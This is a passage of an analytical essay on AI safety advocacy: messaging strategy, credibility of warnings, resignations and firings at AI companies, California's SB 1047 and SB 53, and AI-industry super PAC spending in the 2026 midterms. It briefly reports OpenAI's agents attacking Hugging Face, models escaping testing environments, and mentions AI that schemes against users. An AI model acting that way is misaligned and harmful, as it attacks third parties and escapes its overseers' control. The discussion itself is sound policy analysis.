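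The largest possible gain from recruiting is a leading company that would support a slowdown. Some of Ngo's readers already count Anthropic's existence as a benefit for this reason. Ngo doubts that the support would survive a real test. He imagines Anthropic's leaders reasoning that, because they are so altruistic, the world would suffer if they lost ground, so they shouldn't give up much for a pause. He would trust the company more if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment, because its claim to deserve power would then rest on more than its leaders' high opinion of themselves. In autumn 2026, both Amodei and Altman spoke about the danger of AI at the United Nations Security Council. If Altman says much the same as Amodei, calling for caution is not yet a reason to prefer Anthropic. Delaying a profitable model while rivals went ahead would be better evidence of a company's willingness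 to slow down.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In it, he admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

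Colleagues had warned Bengio for a long time without success, and he changed his mind when ChatGPT showed him that AI was much further along than he had assumed. This fits Ngo's expectation that competent people will start to worry on their own as AI advances. It also suggests that a decade of outreach may have mattered less to researchers like Bengio than the capabilities that some of its recruits helped to build. The warnings may still have helped, since they gave him an explanation when he went looking for one. Bengio now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and others had listened earlier.

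Bengio argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claims that each company must win because only it can be trusted and that America must beat China. He also cites Coxon, who described people at Anthropic as having accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Such people stay because they consider only the effect of their own departure. Each may be right that quitting alone would change little, but the company depends on them as a group.

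Bengio concedes that there are reasons to stay, above all that insiders have much more information and far greater resources than the public. Others would add that a company can replace those who leave with people who worry less. A safety researcher who resigns also loses the chance to object to a particular release. Coxon's colleagues who endorsed his warning could, at least for a while, criticise the race publicly and still attend the meetings where the company made its decisions.

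Which side is right depends partly on how many people leave. A company can replace five people who leave a large safety team. But if most of the team leaves, other staff and customers will ask why, and there may not be enough experienced replacements. Somebody who would leave only as part of a large group could promise to resign once a certain number of colleagues had made the same promise. Without such an arrangement, the most worried people are likely to leave first, and those who remain will be the least inclined to object.

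They could join Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design and does not scheme against its users. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says it still lacks time and people. The appeal therefore also recruits for an organisation that intends to build powerful AI more safely than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic began with similar promises. Unlike them, LawZero has no shareholders, but OpenAI had none either when Musk and Altman founded it as a nonprofit.

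## Should public messages be chosen for their effect?

Bengio was writing to researchers who could judge his reasons for themselves. Advocates who want a law have to win over officials and voters who know much less about AI. Backward reasoning suggests that they adjust what they say so that their proposals sound reasonable, because the public is then more likely to support them. So an advocate who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may talk in public about fake videos and job losses, and mention extinction only to people who already worry about it.

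Advocates can adjust a message for its effect without misleading anyone. For example, an advocate might tell a senator that she would like to stop the development of superhuman AI, then ask for a testing requirement because it has the votes to pass. She would mislead the senator if she said that a testing requirement would be enough. People who advise advocates to sound moderate often don't say whether they mean asking for less or claiming that less would be enough.

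### The case for saying everything

MIRI mostly did technical research until 2023, when it began seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Several people advised its new communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window (the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable), and build up credibility instead of using it up by being weird. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejected this advice and said it wanted to "shatter" the window.

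MIRI had noticed that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public, so hardly anyone was stating the blunt version. It also believed that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Its main reason for speaking bluntly was that a weaker message could not produce a strong enough law. Legislators normally bargain, and MIRI feared they would weaken a shutdown until it was useless unless they understood that the danger extended to their own children.

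MIRI also reasons backward. It starts from the goal of a worldwide shutdown, asks what officials would have to believe before they ordered one, and concludes that it must tell them everything. It wrote that it chose the tone it thought had the best chance of success, and it accepted that some officials might stop inviting it for a while. Its decision to be candid therefore depends partly on a forecast of how officials will react, which could be wrong.

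The doubtful step is the claim that full understanding is necessary. Few of the politicians who agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 could have followed the chemistry of the ozone layer. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their use of the worst chemicals, and later amendments phased them out. That moderate first demand turned out very well, but the scientists who supported it had said openly what they thought the chemicals were doing. MIRI also makes the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the rules and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they decided to.

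MIRI's strategy included plans for a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published it in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it became a bestseller. That was a lot of attention for an organisation that had expected to spend $5.6 million on all its work in 2024. It is hard to tell how many minds the book changed, since people who buy a book with that title may already be worried. MIRI had admitted that it was hard to measure which channels worked, and had asked supporters to report what happened when they showed people its material.

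Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, went further in a 2023 essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They accused people of lying if they privately wanted to stop the development of AGI but publicly backed milder measures. Such people also make it harder for everyone else to find out how many others agree with them.

Some readers objected that leaving something out is not a lie. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to the essay, describes one version of this objection, which is that the courtroom oath would not need to mention "the whole truth" separately if omissions were lies. That may be right about the word "lie", but the oath includes the phrase because a witness can mislead a jury without saying anything false. Huppert and Levine, whose research Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others,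 and they include dodging. By this standard, an advocate who worries most about extinction can talk to a senator about child safety without bringing extinction up, but she is being dishonest if the senator asks what worries her most and she says "fake videos".

A commenter on *What just happened?* thought the answer was simple enough for a five-year-old: people should say true things and not lie or strategically hide their views. That rule is less help in deciding how much information to volunteer. Even MIRI has kept quiet about some of its work with officials and others for reasons of discretion or timing, which isn't the same as hiding its views.

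### What message tests have found

Advocates can test which messages persuade people, as advertisers do, but there is little public evidence of this kind about AI risk. gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026) describes a large British study that compared arguments against AI. The claim that AI will cause human extinction did badly, while arguments about AI in warfare, the environmental impact of data centres, job losses and the safety of children did much better. However, this account comes from Ng, who has mocked fears of dangerous AI for years and gave no full reference for the study. Without the number of participants and the size of the differences, advocates can't tell whether the more successful arguments changed many minds or just a few more than the others.

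*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence on a narrower question, whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This undermines one common reason for keeping quiet about extinction. But the experiments measured worry shortly after people read a headline, and a campaign needs that worry to last until a vote.

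Small tests can also mislead. If two messages each persuade about half the people who hear them, but their true rates differ by three percentage points, a test needs about 4,400 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing eight messages this way would take about 35,000 people. An advocate who tries eight messages on a few hundred people each will probably pick one that scored well by chance.

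Testing a message's wording cannot settle how people will respond when a different speaker delivers it after different events. The extinction message lost in the study Ng described in April 2026. But in September, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

The choice of message also affects what people end up supporting. A campaign that wins the public over by talking about child safety may well get a child safety law, such as one requiring age checks on chatbots. Age checks could be a good idea, but they would do nothing about a model that breaks out of its testing environment.

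### How much a warning is worth

Listeners who know that an advocate picks words for their effect will believe the advocate less, and Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and the advocate always warns when it is. If the advocate also warns in 10% of harmless cases, 100 cases produce 20 true warnings and 8 false ones. A warning raises the listener's belief to 20/28, or about 71%. If the advocate warns in 60% of harmless cases, there are 48 false warnings, and a warning raises the listener's belief only to 20/68, or about 29%.

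Suppose an official acts only on dangers that seem more likely than not. The official will ignore an advocate who warns in 60% of harmless cases, even when the danger is real. But the official will still act as long as true warnings outnumber false ones, which allows the advocate to raise a false alarm in nearly a quarter of harmless cases. Some exaggeration can therefore work even on people who know about it. But the advocate doesn't know how many false alarms the official will tolerate, and may find out only by exceeding that limit just before a warning that matters.

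An advocate can raise many false alarms without saying anything false. Suppose a dangerous model does something alarming in every test, and a harmless one does so in 10% of tests. If the advocate runs ten independent tests and publicises only the most alarming result, a harmless model will look alarming about 65% of the time. A listener who knows this, and who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, should raise that estimate only to about 28%. An alarming result from a single test chosen in advance would have raised it to 71%. Careful listeners therefore want to know what else an advocate looked at, even when everything the advocate said was true.

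Econlib presents the self-interested case for never lying, which is that people known for telling the truth are more likely to be believed later. This argument holds only if listeners punish dishonesty, and sometimes they reward it. In 2007 the National Football League fined the coach Bill Belichick for filming an opponent's signals. His team won every regular-season game, and sportswriters voted him coach of the year. An advocate's supporters may also forgive an exaggerated statistic, but the undecided officials whom AI advocates most need to persuade have less reason to forgive it.

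A warning becomes more believable when the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose an employee would resign in protest in 30% of cases where the danger is real and in 2% of cases where it isn't. A resignation then raises a listener's belief that the danger is real from 20% to about 79%, even though most employees who saw a real danger would have kept their jobs. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

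Kulveit pointed out a problem with this example in the discussion of *What just happened?*. Somebody with even more foresight than Kokotajlo would not have joined OpenAI, so hardly anyone would have noticed their warnings. People can only give up a valuable position if they have one, so the most credible critics of the companies tend to be people who helped them.

A single resignation from a large company is also weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. If 4,000 people work there, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of sincerely but wrongly deciding to resign in protest, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Outsiders need to know whether informed colleagues agree with the person who left, and finding out depends on whether those colleagues will speak.

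### What people learn from silence

Grace (2021) discusses a 1968 experiment because Yudkowsky has used it to explain why people don't react to the danger of AI. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané asked people to fill out questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three. If people in groups had acted as they did alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. Perhaps each person saw that the other two looked calm and concluded that there was no fire, or perhaps nobody wanted to be the only one who looked frightened.

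Safety researchers who look calm in public may have the same effect on everyone else. Suppose the advocate still raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, but fear now keeps the advocate quiet in half of the dangerous ones. If 20 out of 100 cases are dangerous, the advocate says nothing in 10 of them and in 72 of the 80 harmless ones. A listener who hears nothing should then put the chance of danger at 10/82, or about 12%, but one who doesn't know about the fear will conclude that there is no danger at all.

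Ngo makes a similar point about Paul Christiano in *What just happened?*. Christiano tries to act with integrity by imagining that when he picks an option, everybody learns that he is the kind of person who picks it. Someone following this rule at an AI company might decide that it is fine never to criticise their employer, because in the imagined case everyone knows this and can allow for it. Ngo argues that the worst harm happens when people don't know, because they see respected safety researchers working at the company without complaint and trust it more. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and adds that he and most of the alignment researchers at the company did no better.

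### Why so few people criticised OpenAI

Ngo titled the fourth part of his retrospective "Fear and Anticipatory Obedience". The historian Timothy Snyder coined the term "anticipatory obedience". Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026) describes it as a person or institution obeying an autocrat before the autocrat has made any direct threat.

An example from Ngo's own past fits this closely. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone on LessWrong discussed the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. Adam Shimi wrote one of the few posts that did, and when Ngo reread it recently, he discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified to see how "sycophantic" he had been. He doesn't mention anyone at OpenAI asking him to downvote it.

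Politeness made the fear more effective. Members of the community thought they should assume that people who disagreed with them were mistaken rather than dishonest, and for years they gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt. Altman also seemed extremely sincere in person. Several people could each suspect that a leader's safety arguments were an excuse without knowing that the others did too, because nobody said so publicly.

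Fear explains only some of the silence, because some people thought well of OpenAI. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* argued that the world was vilifying the company too much and that this was probably bad for safety. It praised OpenAI's charter for giving staff and the public a standard to hold the company to, and praised the company for discussing its plans openly. An advocate with these views can be candid without sounding more alarmed. But this praise for OpenAI's openness came a year before the public learned about the agreements that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Until then, outsiders had no way to know that some former employees were keeping quiet to protect their shares.

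OpenAI later put pressure on critics outside the company. In October 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", after saying that he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit that didn't receive a subpoena, thought OpenAI was convinced that its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Musk. He pointed out that many of them also criticise Musk's company.

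If a senior employee thinks such a mild sentence could end his career, junior ones will probably say nothing. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo made this point about Resolution, a research organisation whose behaviour he thought violated the principle of free inquiry. He would be just as outspoken himself, but he thought such behaviour made it harder for younger or less wealthy researchers to speak out.

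### The warnings of autumn 2026

In *What just happened?*, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push forward the frontier of AI. Coxon did so soon afterwards, on 8 September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation note, which said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was among the colleagues who endorsed the warning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his reply that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet. Hubinger's reply addresses much of the worry about lone resignations, because he knew the research well, still worked at Anthropic, and did little to help his employer by agreeing.

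Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings, which had attracted far less attention, to matches struck on damp ground. By September, more people outside the industry had begun to think they should pay attention, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the company's AI produced a breakthrough on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lambert also thinks fear spreads because it is such a simple story, and that Coxon had no idea what he was about to set off.

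If Lambert is right, the most widely read warning about AI so far owed little to anyone's messaging strategy. It also gives only limited support to MIRI's strategy. Coxon was as blunt as MIRI recommends, but the public had ignored many others who were just as blunt. Years of candour may have helped indirectly, by making the idea familiar enough that people understood Coxon at once.

A month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

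Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

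Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The effect on their former colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who knows that three people lost their jobs after sharing information with outsiders, but not exactly what they did wrong, has good reason to share less than the rules allow. The three researchers wrote that they feared this had already begun.

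Employees are still talking, though more now do so through reporters. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, although several may have been describing the same conversations. They also risked less than Coxon, who resigned under his own name.

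Open warnings have won attention and some political support. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The companies now call for a coordinated slowdown, but Mills's report suggests that in late November both companies were still building models that their staff feared. MIRI wanted officials to understand the danger because it expected them to act once they did. Over the past three months, a great many people have heard the warning, yet no one has stopped development.

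### Are the warnings hype?

Some people think the warnings are advertising. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) suggests that a cynic could see the companies' reports of escaped models as publicity stunts. Others see them as a sign of sloppy network security. The newsletter also notes that the slowdown the companies propose would require collusion between competitors that would otherwise be improper.

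Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would say the same, so his denial is not evidence. His resignation and the content of his warning are better evidence. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is more likely to attract regulators than customers. The dismissals at OpenAI also fit poorly with the theory that such warnings are marketing, because a company that wanted publicity for the danger of its models would have little reason to dismiss people for how they discussed it with outsiders.

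The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is more plausible when it concerns executives, who can describe the danger in a speech without giving anything up. An executive who says that AI is dangerous and that the right company must therefore build it first is using the warning to promote the company. Even then the warning could be true, because the risk of extinction doesn't shrink when someone hears about it and buys shares in AI companies, or when a chief executive welcomes the purchase.

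Calling AI hype can also be a message chosen for its effect. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective asked whether people who worry about superintelligence should publicly dismiss it to try to burst the investment bubble, and guessed that many thousands already were. The commenter thought they shouldn't. The tactic might scare off some investors, but anyone who had spent 2025 telling the public that AI was a fad would have had trouble getting people to listen to them about the attack on Hugging Face a year later.

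## What happens when the AI safety community enters politics?

Public alarm about AI restrains companies only if somebody turns it into rules that they must obey. The backward argument for political work rests on this premise. In that argument, AI goes well because no company builds a system it can't control, and companies hold back because a law makes them. The law passes because enough legislators vote for it, and they vote for it because somebody briefed them, wrote the text or helped them win office.

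People in the AI safety community have worked on every one of these steps. The most direct method is to tell legislators what to do. In the parliamentary record at openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy of Conjecture urges Canadian MPs to "fully arrest" the development of dangerous superintelligent AI. Others have paid for staff in legislators' offices, drafted and lobbied for bills, and funded candidates. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, urged people at AI companies to think seriously about leaving for government and policy work. He argued that companies had already thought a lot about AGI and were under too much competitive pressure to change, while governments were still unsure what to do.

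Some people who went into policy had no particular law in mind. One member of the community summed up their attitude as a plan to gain power first and later use it for policies that reduce the risk. They planned to choose those policies later, or hoped somebody else would have good ideas by then. Outsiders have most reason to distrust this approach, because they can see people seeking power and nobody can tell them which policies it will be used for.

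In a 2024 talk in Boston, Ngo described what could go wrong. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves, in which people first worked out the ideas, then mobilised money and talent, and then began to affect whole countries. He argued that in the second wave it made sense to try bold projects and hope for a few huge successes, because a failed startup just closes, whereas a bad law can do as much harm as a good one does good. He used environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for blocking nuclear power and so causing climate change. He thought AI safety could do similar damage by concentrating power over AI, worsening relations with China or burying safety techniques in paperwork.

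The nuclear example is too strong, since reactors were also expensive and countries had burned coal for two centuries before anyone protested against nuclear power. Ngo told his audience to take such claims about 80% as strongly as he stated them. But a movement can win a law and regret it. For example, a ban on releasing model weights might prevent some misuse but also stop outside researchers from studying how the models work.

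### A candidate in Oregon

The community's first big election campaign was for Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a political committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, an unusually large sum for a first-time candidate few voters had heard of.

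A committee close to the party's leaders in the House then added almost $1 million. Rival candidates jointly condemned it for taking sides, and the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus spent money to support Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Local reporters kept asking why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about the seat. Salinas won with about twice as many votes as Flynn, who came second with roughly 18%.

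People clearly reacted to the money spent on Flynn's campaign, but it is less clear that the money hurt his chances. He beat several better-known politicians, and without the advertisements he might have finished near the bottom. The spending seems to have both brought him attention and given voters a reason not to support him. How much it hurt the community's reputation depends more on Bankman-Fried, whose company, FTX, collapsed six months later.

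### Fellows in Congress

Placing staff is much cheaper than electing a member of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped fund, trained people in technology policy and paid their salaries while they worked in congressional offices and federal agencies, so offices with small budgets gained someone who understood AI.

In October 2023 Politico published a long article about the programme, saying in the headline that a "billionaire-backed network" of advisers had taken over Washington. It reported that Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some fellows worked for legislators who were writing AI rules. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and to favour licences that would protect the leading companies from competitors. Horizon replied that it did not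 direct its fellows' work.

Outside money for congressional staff is fairly normal. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s, and two months later Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI fellows too. The Horizon fellows stood out because so much of their money came from one foundation with a definite view of the danger from AI. Horizon kept placing fellows after the article, but nobody has shown whether the exposure made the fellows' bosses less willing to listen to them.

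Influence gained through staff and advisers can also disappear at the next election. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, helped with President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office. Many people in AI governance had planned, openly or not, for another Democratic administration. They had reasoned backward from good rules to the officials who would write them, and had paid much less attention to who might replace those officials.

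### Two California bills

State legislators are easier to reach than Congress, and California has most of the frontier companies. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

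OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents said it would send startup founders to prison, because an early draft required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed the criminal penalty and accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress opposed it. Both houses of the legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them.

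Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend something better. The group included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In their report, they called for openness about safety practices, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

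| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and large developers must publish it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Required |
| Main penalty | State lawsuits over harm and unsafe conduct | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Whether the first bill backfired depends on what would have happened without it. It alarmed investors who had taken little interest in state politics, and some of them later paid for a national campaign against such laws. But SB 53 grew directly out of the veto, and it might not exist if Wiener had waited for everyone to agree. The industry's next move also failed. Its allies in Congress backed a provision to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1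 in July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

SB 53 is a success for people who think a modest law can lead to a stronger one. Those who share MIRI's distrust of moderate demands can point to what it left out. One critic observed that the law holds a careless company only to the safety framework the company wrote for itself.

### Accusations of regulatory capture

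Anthropic's support helped SB 53 pass, but it also gave opponents a new argument, that the company was pursuing regulatory capture. This happens when a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself, for instance by asking for paperwork that only a large firm can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the systems the company was building.

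SB 53 itself counts against Sacks's accusation. As Dario Amodei pointed out in his answer, the law's heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so they cost Anthropic money and a new startup almost nothing. A company can still benefit from a law that costs it money, since customers and officials may trust the company more. The accusation was also useful to Sacks whether or not it was true, because it gave people a reason to dismiss the warnings without examining them. Ngo had predicted this kind of reaction to groups that gain influence.

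Encode, another supporter of SB 53, was among the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed. It had filed a legal brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from changing its nonprofit structure. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who was working on SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company wanted to know who was funding a group that had taken Musk's side in court. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

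If OpenAI hoped to discourage its critics, the attempt backfired when Calvin described the subpoena publicly, because far more people then heard of Encode. But a subpoena takes up a small organisation's time and money regardless of press coverage. Calvin spoke out only after Newsom had signed the bill, and a group with fewer lawyers might have stayed quiet.

### The campaign groups

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies launched the largest countermove in August 2025, a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. (A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The network wanted light national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts its initial funds at around $100 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president,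 Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

Supporters of regulation answered with their own network, Public First, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Two smaller groups joined in later. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives most of the sums each side had spent or announced by mid-October.

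| Group | Aim | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | $28.4 million in all |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million for Alex Bores, and a latest gift of $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener for Congress |
| Tomorrow Together | Stronger safeguards | $4 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported |

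Their biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Both networks had arguably wasted their money, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

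The industry's network then had trouble with its own supporters. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. It even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by the end of October, AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

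Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future underestimated how angry OpenAI's employees would be and how much money would come in to oppose it. Their newsletter's reporting had helped anger the staff, so they are not detached observers. Still, the sequence closely resembles what Ngo expected to happen to the AI safety community. One group announced that it would spend heavily to get its way, and this drew in rivals who might otherwise have stayed out.

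### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, with two of its groups spending $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 seats, and that most Republicans in the closest races lost no matter which side of the AI industry's fight had backed them. The same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

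The industry groups could still have claimed a good record, because they had put much of their money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. All 74 of the favourites it supported won, but it won only 10 of its 18 competitive races, and about half its money went to losing efforts. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the groups' money came from crypto, so this result is weaker evidence about AI spending.

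Pro-safety groups deserve the same scrutiny. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that they had "won big". But in a year when Democrats win most close races, a group that supports Democrats will look effective even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing the candidates it supported with similar candidates who got none.

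Analysts also disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) thinks anger about data centres helped (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests, and the polls fit his view better. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote.

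Carson argued that a small number of voters with intense views can matter, as they have on guns and abortion. If 0.5% of voters decide on AI alone and three-quarters of them choose the same candidate, that candidate's lead grows by a quarter of a percentage point compared with an even split. That would change the result only in an extremely close race. AI could have had more influence by adding to voters' other complaints, especially about electricity bills, jobs and corruption. The campaigns seem to have believed it did. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races, and an advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

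This counts against the prediction that political work will mostly backfire on the AI safety community. Its allies spent millions openly, took money from an AI company and asked for strict rules, yet they ended the year with a friendlier Congress. The companies' side drew the worst reaction. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Someone who had followed Ngo's warnings in 2024 and stayed out of politics would have left Leading the Future unopposed.

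The groups still have to turn a friendlier Congress into a law. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, which would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect divisions among the Democrats, who won with many different kinds of candidate. Moratoriums on data centres could slow AI down sooner than any safety law. Goldman Sachs warned investors that they might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. If that happens, part of the slowdown the AI safety community wanted will have come from people who were mostly worried about something else.

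### Does a government that takes AI seriously race to build it?

In the last part of his retrospective, "Deja Vu", Ngo lists strategies he thinks are likely to repeat old mistakes. The first is trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. The community once persuaded rich and clever people that AGI mattered, and some of them founded companies to build it. A government could also respond by trying to build AGI, and it would have an army and far more money.

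*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* makes the argument most bluntly. Campaigners want to convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. For the past hundred years, the essay argues, the government has responded to news of a powerful technology by developing it for military use. One reader agreed and had given the same warning elsewhere. Another disagreed and wished the community had not believed this ten years earlier, because it might then have tried something that worked better.

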